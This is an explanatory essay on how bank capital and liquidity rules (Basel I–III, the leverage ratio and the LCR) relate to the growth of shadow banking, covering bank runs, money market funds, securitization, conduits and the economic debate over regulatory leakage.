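# The growth of shadow banking after bank capital and liquidity regulation

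## What is shadow banking, and what do bank capital and liquidity rules require?

Shadow banking is bank-like lending funded outside banks, without deposit insurance or assured support from a central bank. A fund that makes three-month loans to companies with cash its investors can withdraw the next day is a shadow bank. So is a finance company that funds car loans with short-term debt. Paul McCulley, an economist at the bond manager PIMCO, coined the term in 2007. Officials found it pejorative and since 2018 have used "nonbank financial intermediation" instead, which covers much more than bank-like lending.

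Capital rules set the minimum share of a bank's lending that its shareholders must fund, and liquidity rules set how much the bank must keep in cash or in assets it can sell at once. Governments have tightened these rules several times since 1988, and lending outside banks has repeatedly grown afterwards. Economists still disagree about how much of that growth the rules caused and whether the financial system ended up safer.

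### Why banks are prone to runs

Take an imaginary bank with $100 million of assets.

| What the bank owns | $ million | How it pays for it | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 20 | Insured household deposits | 60 |
| Home mortgages | 30 | Short-term loans from financial firms | 14 |
| Business loans | 50 | Long-term bonds | 20 |
| | | Shareholders' money | 6 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

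Households can withdraw their deposits on any day, and the financial firms can get their money back within the month. The bank could therefore have to repay $74 million quickly, but it has only $20 million in cash and bonds that it could pay out at once. The other $80 million is in loans that borrowers will repay over years. On a normal day this causes no trouble, since some customers withdraw while others pay in. But if all $74 million were withdrawn together, the bank would use up its cash and bonds and have to raise the remaining $54 million by selling loans. A buyer with no time to check the borrowers will pay less than the loans are worth. At 90 cents on the dollar, the bank must sell $60 million of loans to raise $54 million. Even though no borrower has missed a payment, the $6 million loss uses up everything the shareholders put in.

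In a run, depositors or other short-term lenders rush to withdraw because they expect others to. The economists Diamond and Dybvig (2000) gave the classic explanation of why joining a run can be sensible in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, a reprint of a 1983 paper. They showed that ordinary deposit contracts have more than one equilibrium (a pattern of behavior in which nobody gains by acting differently), and that one of these is a run.

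*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrates the model with a numerical example. A hundred people have $1 each. A long-term investment turns $1 into $2 after two periods, but returns only the original $1 if cashed in after one. Each person has a one-in-four chance of needing the money early, and nobody knows in advance who will. A bank pools the $100 and promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and $1.813 to anyone who waits. If only the 25 people who need cash withdraw early, the bank cashes in $32 of its investments to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, enough to pay the other 75 depositors $1.813 each.

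People who dislike risk prefer this deposit to owning the investment directly. Diamond measures the satisfaction from an amount *c* as 1 − 1/*c*, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. On that scale, the deposit averages 0.391 and the investment 0.375. The deposit pays less on average, $1.68 against $1.75, so depositors are in effect giving up seven cents to insure themselves against needing cash at a bad moment.

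The same promise leaves the bank fragile. An early withdrawer takes out $1.28 from an investment that is worth only $1 at that point, and those who wait bear the difference. If a fraction *f* of depositors withdraws early, each of the rest receives

2 × (1 − 1.28*f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

which drops below $1.28 once *f* passes 56.25%. A patient depositor who expects 57 or more of the hundred to withdraw therefore does better by joining them. Before the 79th withdrawer gets paid in full the bank has run out, because 79 × $1.28 is $101.12. Fear of a run is enough to produce one. Diamond adds that a newspaper story could start it even among readers who know the story is false, since they may think the other depositors will act on it. Nothing is wrong with the bank's investments at any point.

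Governments have two main remedies for bank runs. Deposit insurance promises depositors their money even if the bank fails, so they have no reason to rush to withdraw it. Central bank lending allows a sound bank to borrow cash against its loans, so it doesn't have to sell them at a discount. But insured depositors also have no reason to watch what the bank does with their money. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness*, an article on the same model, explains that this tempts the bank to take excessive risks, since it knows that a risky investment will not cause a run. If the investment pays off, the shareholders profit, and if it fails, the insurer covers much of the loss. This is the usual argument for regulating banks whose deposits the state insures. Firms that do a bank's work outside this arrangement escape much of the regulation, but they also lack the guarantee and can suffer runs.

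### Capital, risk weights and the leverage ratio

Capital is the money that shareholders have paid into a bank or left there as profit. When loans go bad, shareholders lose this money before depositors or bondholders lose any. Capital is a source of funding rather than cash in a vault, though journalists often write that banks "hold" it or "set it aside". The imaginary bank has already lent or invested all of its $6 million of capital.

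A capital requirement sets a minimum for this ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

A risk weight is the percentage of an asset's value that counts in the bottom half of the fraction. The first international rules gave a weight of 0% to loans to the governments of rich countries, 50% to home mortgages and 100% to business loans. On those weights the imaginary bank has risk-weighted assets of

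(0% × 20) + (50% × 30) + (100% × 50) = $65 million

and a capital ratio of 6 ÷ 65, or 9.2%. The international minimum is 8%, before the extra buffers that regulators now add. At 8%, a new $1 million business loan requires $80,000 from shareholders, a $1 million mortgage requires $40,000 and a government bond requires nothing.

All of this depends on the weights being right, and some have been badly wrong. European banks could hold Greek government debt at a weight of zero until shortly before Greece defaulted in 2012. The leverage ratio is a cruder check that ignores the weights:

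leverage ratio = capital ÷ total exposure

Total exposure means all the bank's assets at full value, plus derivatives and some commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet. The international minimum is 3%, and only the most loss-absorbing kinds of capital count. The imaginary bank has no derivatives or such commitments, so its leverage ratio is 6 ÷ 100, or 6%. If it replaced all its business loans with government bonds, its risk-weighted assets would fall from $65 million to $15 million and its capital ratio would rise to 40%, but its leverage ratio would stay at 6%. The 8% rule alone would then require only $1.2 million of shareholders' money for $100 million of assets, while the leverage ratio would require $3 million. The drawback of this simple rule is that it requires the same capital for a safe asset as for a risky one, so a bank for which the leverage ratio is the tighter rule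 has some reason to prefer the risky one.

### The liquidity coverage ratio

Capital absorbs losses, but it does not supply cash on the day depositors ask for it, and in Diamond's example a bank with perfectly good investments fails for want of cash. The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) deals with that danger:

LCR = liquid assets ÷ expected net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

The result must be at least 100%. Liquid assets are cash, government bonds and a limited range of other securities that a bank can sell quickly. Banks calculate outflows using assumptions set by the rule, typically that 5% of stable, insured household deposits leave within the month and that financial firms refuse to renew any of the unsecured loans that fall due. The imaginary bank would then lose 5% of its $60 million in household deposits, or $3 million, plus all $14 million from financial firms. If it can subtract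 $2 million of loan repayments it is due to receive that month, its net outflows are $15 million. With $20 million of liquid assets, its LCR is 133%.

If the bank replaced $14 million of its long-term bonds with more short-term loans from financial firms, its net outflows would rise to $29 million and its LCR would fall to 69%. It would have to add $9 million of liquid assets or return to longer-term borrowing. The LCR requires banks to hold the most liquid assets against the funding most likely to run, and very little against ordinary insured deposits.

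In a similar example from Diamond, a bank that expects 25 early withdrawals of $1.28 each can keep $32 of its $100 in short-term assets, exactly enough to meet them. The LCR requires banks to hold enough liquid assets to get through a month of stress, which is still far less than they would need if everyone withdrew.

### The Basel accords

These ratios come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland. Its agreements have no legal force until national authorities write them into their own rules, and national versions differ.

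Basel I, in 1988, introduced the 8% minimum and a short list of fixed risk weights. Loans to companies all carried a 100% weight, however safe the borrower. Basel II, in 2004, kept the 8% but made the weights more sensitive to risk. Banks could use credit ratings, which gave a loan to a top-rated company a 20% weight, or, if supervisors agreed, estimates from their own models. Basel III, which the committee began issuing in 2010 after the financial crisis, required more capital of higher quality. The minimum in common shares and retained profits rose from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5% and more for the largest banks. Basel III also added the leverage ratio, the LCR and a rule requiring stable funding over a one-year horizon. In 2017 the committee limited how far a bank's own models could lower its requirements.

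### The parts of shadow banking

Most of the global figures on lending outside banks come from the *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025), an annual survey of 29 jurisdictions by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities.

Money market funds are the part of shadow banking that most resembles bank deposits. They hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw on demand, usually at a stable price such as $1 a share. They had $12.1 trillion at the end of 2024, and funds with a constant or nearly constant price held 83% of it. An investor who suspects that a $1 share is worth only 99 cents has the same reason to withdraw early as a depositor in Diamond's bank. About half the money is in funds that stick to short-term government debt, where that suspicion seldom arises.

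These funds lend much of their cash through repo, short for repurchase agreement, which is short-term borrowing against securities. A securities dealer might sell $100 million of government bonds to a fund for $98 million and agree to buy them back the next day for $98.01 million. The extra $10,000 is overnight interest. The $2 million gap between the bonds' value and the cash protects the fund if the dealer fails. Repo is safe for the lender as long as the bonds keep their value, but an overnight borrower has to renew or replace the loan every day, and if all its lenders decline to renew, it faces a run. Money market funds are net lenders of almost $3 trillion in this market, according to the Financial Stability Board. Dealers borrow in it, and their repo debts equal about 35% of their assets.

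Securitization turns loans into securities. A lender sells a pool of mortgages or car loans to a legally separate vehicle, which pays for them by issuing bonds and passes the borrowers' repayments on to the bondholders. Usually some bondholders get paid first and others take the first losses. A bank that sells its loans this way and actually transfers the risk no longer needs capital for them, and the Financial Stability Board's survey lists capital benefits among the reasons banks securitize. The vehicles have almost no equity. Most of them now borrow for roughly as long as their loans last, unlike the bank-sponsored conduits before 2008, which bought long-term assets with short-term debt.

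Finance companies resemble banks without deposits. They lend for cars, equipment and consumer purchases, and in some countries for homes, using money raised from markets and banks. Loans make up about two thirds of their assets on average. In six of the jurisdictions surveyed, short-term borrowing from markets and institutions funds more than a fifth of their assets. In the United States, they originate a significant share of home loans but keep few on their books because they sell most of them.

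Finally, credit funds use investors' money to buy bonds or loans. Ordinary bond funds are the largest group in the survey, with about $13 trillion. Many allow daily withdrawals while owning bonds that rarely trade. Such funds were among those with large outflows in March 2020, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Global Monitoring Report on Non-Bank Financial Intermediation 2020* (2020). Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, more often lock investors in for years.

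Together, these firms can do the work of one bank. A finance company lends to a car buyer and sells the loan to a securitization vehicle. A securities dealer buys the vehicle's bonds and borrows against them overnight from a money market fund. Savers can withdraw from the fund at any time, while the car buyer has five years to repay. A bank would have held both the loan and the savers' deposits on its own balance sheet, subject to the ratios above.

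### How large is it?

Two very different figures are used for the size of shadow banking. The broad measure in the Financial Stability Board's survey covers every financial institution that is not a bank, a central bank or a public financial institution. These institutions held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51.0% of the world's financial assets, while banks held 38.0%. Press reports tend to lead with this broad figure. Bloomberg's *Shadow Banks Cross $250 Trillion Mark As Watchdog Warns on Data* (2025) used the term "shadow banking" for all of it.

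Calling the whole total shadow banking is a mistake, or at least a very loose use of the term, because it includes pension funds and insurers. A pension fund whose members cannot withdraw their savings for thirty years has little in common with a bank. In its summary of the survey, the Financial Stability Board (2025) put the total without pension funds, insurers and a few service firms at $169.4 trillion. That figure still includes equity funds, which own shares and do not lend. Equity funds grew 22.4% in 2024, and rising share prices accounted for more than 85% of the increase in the assets they managed.

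The narrow measure is closer to what most people mean by shadow banking. It counts entities involved in providing credit if national authorities judge that they could pose bank-like risks, e.g. because they depend on short-term debt or their investors can run. It also covers regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging an activity to face lighter rules without changing much of its substance. On this measure, the sector held $76.3 trillion at the end of 2024, or 15.4% of financial assets.

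| Activity in the narrow measure | Typical entities | $ trillion, end of 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds open to runs | Money market, bond and mixed funds, credit hedge funds | 58.1 | 76.1% |
| Lending that depends on short-term funding | Finance companies | 6.1 | 8.0% |
| Securitization | Securitization vehicles | 5.3 | 7.0% |
| Market trading that depends on short-term funding | Securities dealers outside banking groups | 4.9 | 6.4% |
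| Insuring or guaranteeing credit | Mortgage insurers, financial guarantors | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Not allocated | Various | 1.7 | 2.3% |

The narrow figure probably overstates the danger by ignoring safeguards already in place, such as limits on what a fund may buy. But it also leaves out most private credit, because funds that lock investors in and borrow little do not meet the test. Where the data permit, it also excludes finance companies and dealers that belong to banking groups, on the grounds that bank supervisors already cover them.

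The choice of dates also affects what these totals suggest about bank rules. The broad share rose from 42% in 2008 to 49.5% in 2019, by the Financial Stability Board's count at the time. Banks were adapting to Basel III over that period, which is consistent with the view that the rules pushed business out of banks, but the prices of the assets that funds own also rose, which increases the nonbank total even without new lending. The share then slipped to 48.3% in 2020, when banks and central banks grew at their fastest rate since the 2008 crisis (Financial Stability Board, 2021). The Financial Stability Board describes the 2024 share of 51.0% as "similar to pre-pandemic levels". Between 2018 and 2023, banks grew slightly faster than nonbanks, at 6.3% a year against 5.9%.

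The narrow measure rose slightly over the same period, from 14.2% of financial assets in the Financial Stability Board's (FSB's) figures for 2019 to 15.4% in 2024, though data revisions make comparisons between editions approximate. The next figures are due in a monitoring dashboard, which the *FSB Work Programme for 2026* (2026) lists for December 2026. The dashboard had not appeared by December 5.

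Banks still hold 81.3% of the loans in the Financial Stability Board's survey, while nonbanks hold 61.4% of the bonds and other debt securities. Banks' share of all financial assets is 58.6% in emerging economies and 32.4% in advanced ones. The United States is one of seven jurisdictions where funds, dealers, finance companies and similar firms hold more financial assets than banks. A large shift in one country's mortgages or company loans can easily be too small to notice in a world total, so most of the useful evidence on the rules' effects comes from single countries and single kinds of loan.

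## Why would stricter rules for banks move lending elsewhere?

Shareholders take the first losses on a bank's loans, so they expect a higher return than depositors and bondholders do. If stricter rules make a bank fund more of each loan with shareholders' money, it may need to charge borrowers more, and a lender outside the rules can then undercut it. Economists disagree about how big this cost gap is and whether a small gap would move much lending.

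### The cost gap

Suppose a bank lends $1 for a year. Shareholders fund a share *k* of the loan and want a return of *rE*. Depositors and other creditors fund the rest at an interest rate of *rD*. The bank pays tax at a rate *t* on its profits, and it can deduct interest from those profits but not dividends. Ignoring bad loans and running costs, a loan rate of *L* leaves an after-tax profit of

(1 − t) × [L − (1 − k) × rD]

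To satisfy the shareholders, this must equal k × rE. Solving for *L* gives the break-even loan rate:

L = [k × rE + (1 − k) × (1 − t) × rD] ÷ (1 − t)

In this example, equity costs 10%, debt costs 3%, the tax rate is 21%, and the capital share rises from 8% to 12%.

| Capital share | Shareholders' part, including tax | Creditors' part | Break-even loan rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.01% | 2.76% | 3.77% |
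| 12% | 1.52% | 2.64% | 4.16% |

The bank has to charge 0.39 percentage points more on the loan, or about $3,900 a year on $1 million. The same rule change adds 0.19 points for a mortgage, which has a 50% risk weight.

### The Modigliani–Miller objection

This calculation assumes that shareholders still want 10% after the bank has become safer. In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, under idealized conditions, a firm's mix of debt and equity has no effect on its total cost of funds. The loans are equally risky however the bank funds them. If 12 cents of equity stand behind each dollar of loans instead of 8, each cent bears two thirds as much risk. The extra return shareholders want over the 3% paid to creditors should then fall by a third, from 7 points to 4.67, which makes the cost of equity 7.67%. The break-even rate at 12% capital is then 3.80%, only 0.03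 points higher than before. The increase comes entirely from the tax deduction the bank loses when it replaces debt with equity.

Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2013), in *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation*, centered their case for much higher capital requirements on this objection. They accept that banks would lose some tax relief and some of the savings they get on borrowing because creditors expect a government rescue. But taxpayers provide both subsidies, so the public gets back what the banks lose, and the cost to society is close to zero. This is a good answer to the claim that capital requirements damage the economy, but a weaker one to the claim that they move lending, because a bank sets its prices by its own costs, including lost subsidies.

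How far the cost of equity falls is an empirical question. Elliott (2009), in *Quantifying the Effects on Lending of Increased Capital Requirements*, used a fuller version of the loan formula to estimate the effect of raising capital from 6% to 10% of a loan. If investors' required returns did not change, the loan rate would rise by 0.77 percentage points. It would rise by 0.45 points if shareholders accepted 14% instead of 15% and creditors also accepted slightly less, and by 0.20 points if banks also trimmed their costs and chose loans a little more carefully. Elliott doubted that returns would fall as far as the theory implies, because most of a bank's creditors are insured depositors, who have little reason to accept less from a safer bank.

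Kashyap, Stein and Hanson (2010), in *An Analysis of the Impact of "Substantially Heightened" Capital Requirements*, tested the theory on large US banks from 1976 to 2008 using beta, a measure of how strongly a share price moves with the whole stock market. The typical bank had a beta of 0.90 and equity of about 7% of assets. In theory, doubling the equity should halve the beta to 0.45. They estimated that it would fall to 0.58, around 70% of the predicted drop. The comparison is only rough support for the theory, because banks with safer loans may choose different amounts of capital.

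They then estimated that ten extra percentage points of capital would raise loan rates by 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points in the long run. The lower figure counts only the lost tax deduction on interest, assuming a 35% tax rate and a 7% interest rate. (At today's 21% tax rate, it would be about 0.15.) The higher figure also reflects that investors accept less interest on short-term, money-like debt, and it includes what the paper calls an arbitrary fudge factor. For a four-point increase in capital like the one in the table, loan rates would rise by 0.10 to 0.18 points.

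### Why a small gap might still matter

Kashyap and colleagues argue that banks strongly resist holding more capital, even if it costs little, because of the way they compete. A car maker with a strong brand or better engineering can survive slightly more expensive financing. For many kinds of loan, though, cheap funding is a bank's main advantage, since the borrower gets the same dollars from any lender. They suggest that a bank whose funding costs 0.20 percentage points more than its rivals' may lose most of its business. Many borrowers could therefore end up with a different lender, even though borrowers as a group would hardly notice the higher rate.

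The 0.20 figure is only an illustration, but they did test whether competition pushes capital down. US states lifted their limits on bank branches and on out-of-state owners at different dates before 1994. Bank equity averaged just over 7% of assets. It fell by about 0.3 percentage points after the branching reforms and by another 0.2 after the ownership reforms. After the branching reforms, the best-capitalized banks cut their ratios by 0.6 to 0.7 points, while the ratios of the least-capitalized banks fell by only about 0.1. This is decent evidence that banks hold less capital when competition from other banks increases, but it doesn't show that business leaves banks altogether.

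The paper gives one possible example. By 2007, funds and other institutional investors were financing more than 60% of new US loans to heavily indebted companies, up from 15% in 2001. Many of these loans went into securitization vehicles whose equity was typically about 11% of their funding. Under the Basel II proposals, a bank might have needed 15%. That difference would have given the vehicles an advantage of 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points, which the authors thought could have been enough to move the lending out of banks. They called this a conjecture, and in 2010 they knew of no important case in which anyone had convincingly shown that capital rules drove a major activity completely out of banks. The Clearing House Association, which large banks own, funded the paper, but the paper concluded that governments should raise bank capital and regulate shadow banks more.

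### When a stricter rule backfires: Plantin's model

Some lending moves because stricter rules raise banks' costs relative to those of lenders the rules don't cover. In *Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation*, Plantin (2015) goes further and argues that a stricter capital requirement can leave the public bearing more risk than before.

In the model, a bank owns loans. Part of the repayment is certain, and the rest, *R*, arrives only if the loans turn out well, which has a probability of *p*. The bank can sell claims on these repayments to households and put the cash into some other investment that outsiders won't fund. Households use the claims as money, to pay businesses. A business has to plan its output before it knows what its customers' claims will be worth, and if it guesses wrong it pays to adjust. If the bank has sold a share *s* of the risky repayments, the expected cost of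 adjusting is

½ × a × p × (1 − p) × (s × R)²

where *a* measures how expensive it is to change plans. The bank bears none of this cost, so without regulation it sells everything. A capital requirement here is a cap on *s*, and a stricter requirement is a lower cap.

The regulator can see what the bank sells to households. It cannot see what the bank sells to a money market fund, which raises its cash from the same households and passes the risk on to them. The bank gets a worse price from the fund, however. When it sells openly, it commits itself to selling the same share whatever it later learns about its loans, so buyers pay the average value, *p* for each dollar of risky repayment. In the hidden market it sells after learning how the loans are doing. A bank with bad loans always wants to sell. A bank with good loans sells only if it has a valuable use for the cash, which has a probability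 of *q*. The fund cannot tell the two apart, so it pays

r = p × q ÷ (1 − p + p × q)

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, a dollar of risky repayment sells for 90 cents openly and about 82 cents in the hidden market.

Suppose the risky repayments total $100 million, and a bank with a good investment is willing to sell at the hidden price until it has raised $85.5 million.

| Cap on open sales, $ million | Cash raised openly | Hidden sales | Cash from hidden sales | Total risk sold |
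|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 85.5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| 75 | 67.5 | 22 | 18 | 97 |
| 45 | 40.5 | 55 | 45 | 100 |

At these prices, lowering the cap from $95 million to $75 million removes $20 million of open sales and adds $22 million of hidden ones. The bank ends up with the same cash and is no better off, while households carry more risk.

A looser rule can therefore do better. Suppose a regulator who could see everything would set the cap at $75 million. With the hidden market, that cap leaves households with $97 million of risk, while a cap of $95 million leaves them with only $95 million because the bank no longer finds hidden sales worthwhile. If the ideal cap is already $95 million or more, the hidden market makes no difference. Plantin finds that a very strict cap can be best if risky claims do a great deal of harm and few banks have a reason to use the hidden market. Under such a cap,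 banks that use the hidden market sell everything, but those with good loans and no pressing need for cash stay out of it and become very safe.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the regulator cannot see the hidden sales. Admati and colleagues argue that this assumption does not fit the years before 2008. Supervisors could have required banks to count the vehicles they sponsored as their own, or applied existing limits on large exposures to the guarantees, but chose not to. Kashyap and colleagues agree that regulators fully understood many of these schemes, but are more pessimistic because the schemes lasted more than a decade anyway. If a regulator sees the hidden sales and does nothing, the bank is in much the same position as if the regulator could not see them.

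The model's result also depends on hidden selling staying fairly cheap as it grows. In the main version, each extra dollar of sales takes the same discount. When Plantin lets the discount grow with volume, a stricter rule backfires only if the discount rises slowly compared with the decline in what the bank earns on extra cash. Otherwise, hidden sales would replace only part of the open ones, and tightening would still reduce total risk.

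The model makes two other assumptions that are easier to overlook. The bank must value cash now more than the repayments it gives up, which means the Modigliani–Miller result has to fail by a meaningful amount. The risk must also end up in claims that people use as money. If a pension fund with no need for the cash bought the loans and kept them, the harm in the model would not occur. *The Unintended Consequences of Banking Regulations* (Xie, 2022) reviews Plantin's model and two later ones. It finds that all three predict that higher capital requirements enlarge shadow banking, but the later two still support requiring more capital than banks would choose for themselves.

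### What makes leakage large or small

Leakage is the part of a rule's intended effect that is offset by growth among lenders the rule doesn't cover. It should be larger when the rule creates a larger cost gap between banks and those lenders, which depends on how much banks change their behavior. Many banks already hold more capital than required. In a study of UK banks described by Kashyap and colleagues, Francis and Osborne estimated that a one-percentage-point increase in a bank's required capital ratio raised the bank's target ratio by about 0.65 percentage points.

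Lending is also more likely to move if capital requirements rise quickly. Banks dislike selling new shares because investors suspect that managers sell when the price is too high. A bank that suddenly has to raise its capital ratio from 8% to 12% may cut its lending instead, and some of its borrowers will look elsewhere. Peek and Rosengren found that after Japanese share prices collapsed around 1990, the US branches of Japanese banks cut their loans by about 6% for each percentage point that the parent's capital ratio fell. Kashyap and colleagues consider this study the cleanest evidence of the effect, and they would give banks time to build up capital from profits. Admati and colleagues would move faster by having regulators stop dividends and order banks to issue shares. Such an order would also prevent investors from reading a share sale as bad news about one bank.

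Even a large gap moves little lending if borrowers can't easily switch. A small company's bank often knows things about it that a new lender would have to learn, so the company may not switch over a difference of 0.20 points, though it probably would over a full point. Elliott expected consumers to ignore small differences too. Large companies have more choice, but by 2009 they had already moved most of their borrowing to the bond market and still used banks mostly for credit lines, which markets are bad at supplying. Standard loans that investors can value without knowing the borrower personally are the most likely to move.

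The outside lender also has to fund itself. In the first example, the bank's break-even rate at 12% capital was 4.16%. A nonbank with 8% equity and the same tax rate and cost of equity can match this if it borrows at 3.42% or less. That may be hard without insured deposits, but to match the bank before the rule changed, it would have had to borrow at 3%, the bank's own rate. If its creditors insist on 20% equity and its shareholders still want 10%, it would have to borrow at about 2.0%, which is less than the bank pays, so capital rules would give it no chance to compete. Admati and colleagues point out that unregulated firms without a bank's backing tend to borrow less than banks.

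A shadow bank with little equity can borrow more easily if a bank or the state promises to help it, because creditors then worry less about its own equity. Admati and colleagues argue that the vehicles that did the damage in 2007 had practically no equity and could not have borrowed without bank guarantees, so regulators could have controlled them by controlling the guarantees. Kashyap and colleagues are less confident, because some vehicles relied on companies other than banks for emergency cash. In a boom, when lenders accept little protection from almost anybody, a shadow bank can also borrow without a bank's help, and that may be exactly when regulators are raising capital requirements for banks. Kashyap and colleagues seem to have the better argument about booms, though Admati and colleagues are probably right about the vehicles that failed in 2007.

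### Selling the risk and selling it in name only

Suppose a bank has $100 million of business loans and an 8% capital requirement, so shareholders must fund $8 million. It then sells the loans to a hedge fund without guaranteeing them. If borrowers default, the fund takes the loss and the bank suffers at most some damage to its reputation, so the bank no longer needs the $8 million. Whether the financial system is safer depends on whether the fund bought the loans with its investors' long-term money or with overnight borrowing.

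The bank can instead sell the loans to a conduit it has set up and promise to repay the conduit's short-term lenders if they want their money back. US rules from 2004 counted many such promises at a tenth of their value if the contract called them liquidity support rather than insurance against bad loans. Shareholders then had to fund only $0.8 million. In practice the bank was still exposed to nearly all the losses, because lenders would ask for their money back once the loans looked doubtful, well before enough borrowers had defaulted to cancel the promise.

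Both sales move $100 million off the bank's books. To limit the risk after the sale to the hedge fund, a supervisor needs some authority over the fund or its lenders. After the sale to the conduit, the risk stays with the bank, so the supervisor can deal with it by requiring the bank to hold the full $8 million of capital against its promise.

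## How did money market funds and bank-sponsored vehicles grow before 2008?

The first money market fund opened in the United States in 1972, sixteen years before the first Basel accord. A limit on the interest banks could pay savers, not a capital rule, created the opportunity for it. By the 2000s money market funds had become the main lenders to banks' conduits. Capital rules had much more to do with the growth of the conduits than with the growth of the funds.

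### A cap on deposit interest

From 1933, federal law limited the interest that US banks could pay on deposits. The limits, known as Regulation Q, caused little trouble until inflation rose in the late 1960s. Most Americans then earned less than 5% on their savings while paying 10% or more to borrow, according to Financial History (2024). Wealthy people could get market rates by buying Treasury bills, which required at least $10,000.

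A money market fund got around this by pooling small sums. If twenty savers each put $5,000 into a fund that earns 9% on Treasury bills and keeps 0.5% for expenses, each receives $425 a year, compared with $250 at a bank with a 5% cap. Regulation Q moved savings out of banks by prohibiting them from offering better rates, even when they might have been able to afford them. A capital requirement instead moves lending out of banks by raising what they need to charge borrowers.

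Cook and Duffield, in *Money Market Mutual Funds*, counted roughly 35 funds with just under $4 billion at the end of 1975, most of them founded after market interest rates rose sharply in 1974. By 1982, more than 160 funds held about $190 billion, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Meeting the challenges of a new banking era*. *Depository disintermediation and the equilibrium quantity of money market mutual funds* (1991), a statistical study of 1971 to 1984, found that the widening gap between market rates and capped deposit rates influenced the number of funds.

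The cap explains the start of the industry better than its later growth. Congress voted in 1980 to phase out the cap, partly because customers were moving so much money from banks to the funds. Yet the number of funds rose from 90 in 1980 to 649 in 1990, according to Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025).

By then the funds had other advantages. Banks had to keep part of their deposits at the Federal Reserve without earning interest, and funds did not. In 1981 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Paul Volcker, argued for extending this requirement to the funds, but Congress accepted the industry's argument that they were too different from banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the funds, had tried in 1977 to restrict the accounting methods that let them report a steady $1 share price. It dropped the attempt after the industry resisted, and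 in 1983 it limited what the funds could buy instead. The funds could therefore keep offering something very like a bank deposit without deposit insurance or a bank's reserves or capital.

### From savers to bank vehicles

By the end of the 1980s, money market funds had about half their assets in commercial paper, short-term debt that companies sell to investors. Sunderam (2013) reports in *Money Creation and the Shadow Banking System* that the funds held more than half of all commercial paper before the financial crisis. Pension funds, insurers and other mutual funds together held less than a tenth.

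Conduits issued asset-backed commercial paper, which was meant to be repaid from a pool of loans or securities. Money market funds could buy only highly rated short-term debt, so many banks arranged top ratings and short maturities for their conduits' paper to attract the funds' money. In July 2007, $1.3 trillion of this paper was outstanding, compared with $940 billion of Treasury bills (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013, *Securitization without risk transfer*).

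### How a conduit worked

Suppose a bank wants to finance $100 of business loans that borrowers will repay over five years.

1. The bank sets up a conduit. The conduit sells $100 of 30-day commercial paper to money market funds and uses the cash to buy the loans.
2. After 30 days, the conduit sells new paper and repays the old paper with the proceeds. It has to do this about sixty times before the loans mature.
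3. The bank promises to repay the funds if the conduit cannot find buyers for new paper. In return, it collects a fee or keeps the conduit's profits.

A conduit could buy securities created by other lenders instead of buying its sponsor's loans. European banks sponsored all ten of the largest conduits at the start of 2007, but at least five of those conduits held mainly US assets.

At 8%, the bank would need $8 of capital to hold these loans on its own books. If it provided a short-term liquidity guarantee for them instead, it would need no capital before September 2004 and $0.80 from then on, when US rules counted a tenth of the guarantee. The requirement also depended on the risk weight of the underlying assets. Top-rated securities had a 20% weight, so $100 of them required $1.60 on the bank's books and $0.16 in a conduit under the 2004 rules.

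Sponsors used four types of guarantee. The table shows each type's share of the paper outstanding in January 2007 and the percentage of its July 2007 paper that had defaulted by the end of 2008.

| Guarantee | What the sponsor promised | Share of paper | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | To repay maturing paper whatever the assets were worth | 13% | 0% |
| Liquidity | To repay maturing paper unless the assets were already in default | 61% | 0% |
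| Extendible notes | The same as a liquidity guarantee, but the conduit could delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | 19% | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | The same as a liquidity guarantee, but for only part of the vehicle's debt | 7% | 16.6% |

In an earlier version of the paper, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2010) wrote that around 25% of a structured investment vehicle's debt was covered. Regulators required full capital for credit guarantees because they reasoned that only these guarantees exposed the bank to bad loans.

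In practice, a liquidity guarantee exposed the bank almost as much. Contracts usually defined default as a downgrade below investment grade or as late payments passing a set level, and both take time. Suppose the conduit's loans fall in value to $90 in March, but late payments will not reach the set level until June. The money market funds refuse to renew their paper, and all of them have to be repaid by the end of April. The bank pays them $100 and gets loans worth $90, so it loses $10 when the rule required it to hold $0.80 of capital.

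Chen (2022), in *Market Discipline and Regulatory Arbitrage*, reached the same conclusion with a formal model. In the model, the bank bears more of the loss when the commercial paper has a shorter maturity, and if the maturity is short enough, the liquidity guarantee works like a credit guarantee. The capital rule did not take maturity into account.

### The 2004 rule

The bankruptcy of the energy company Enron in 2001 nearly ended this saving. Enron had hidden debt in vehicles that resembled conduits, and the board that sets US accounting standards responded by telling companies to put such vehicles on their balance sheets. If bank regulators had adopted the same treatment for capital requirements, banks would have had to hold full capital against the conduits' assets.

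The four federal banking agencies decided otherwise in July 2004. Their rule, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), permanently excluded the conduits' assets from the sponsors' risk-weighted assets. It also required sponsors to count 10% of their short-term liquidity guarantees when calculating risk-weighted assets, up from zero. The agencies had proposed 20%, but commenters called that too high in seven of the thirteen letters, and one warned that US banks would lose out to foreign banks and nonbank sources of funding. The agencies accepted that past losses had been low and settled on 10%, which they thought was closer to the capital banks themselves kept against these guarantees.

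They did not overlook the danger entirely. The rule describes a bank having to buy a conduit's assets at the first sign of trouble, and it concludes that even a short-term guarantee carries credit risk. This supports Admati and colleagues' objection to Plantin's model, since the regulators could see the guarantees but badly underestimated them. (They ended the exemption in 2010.)

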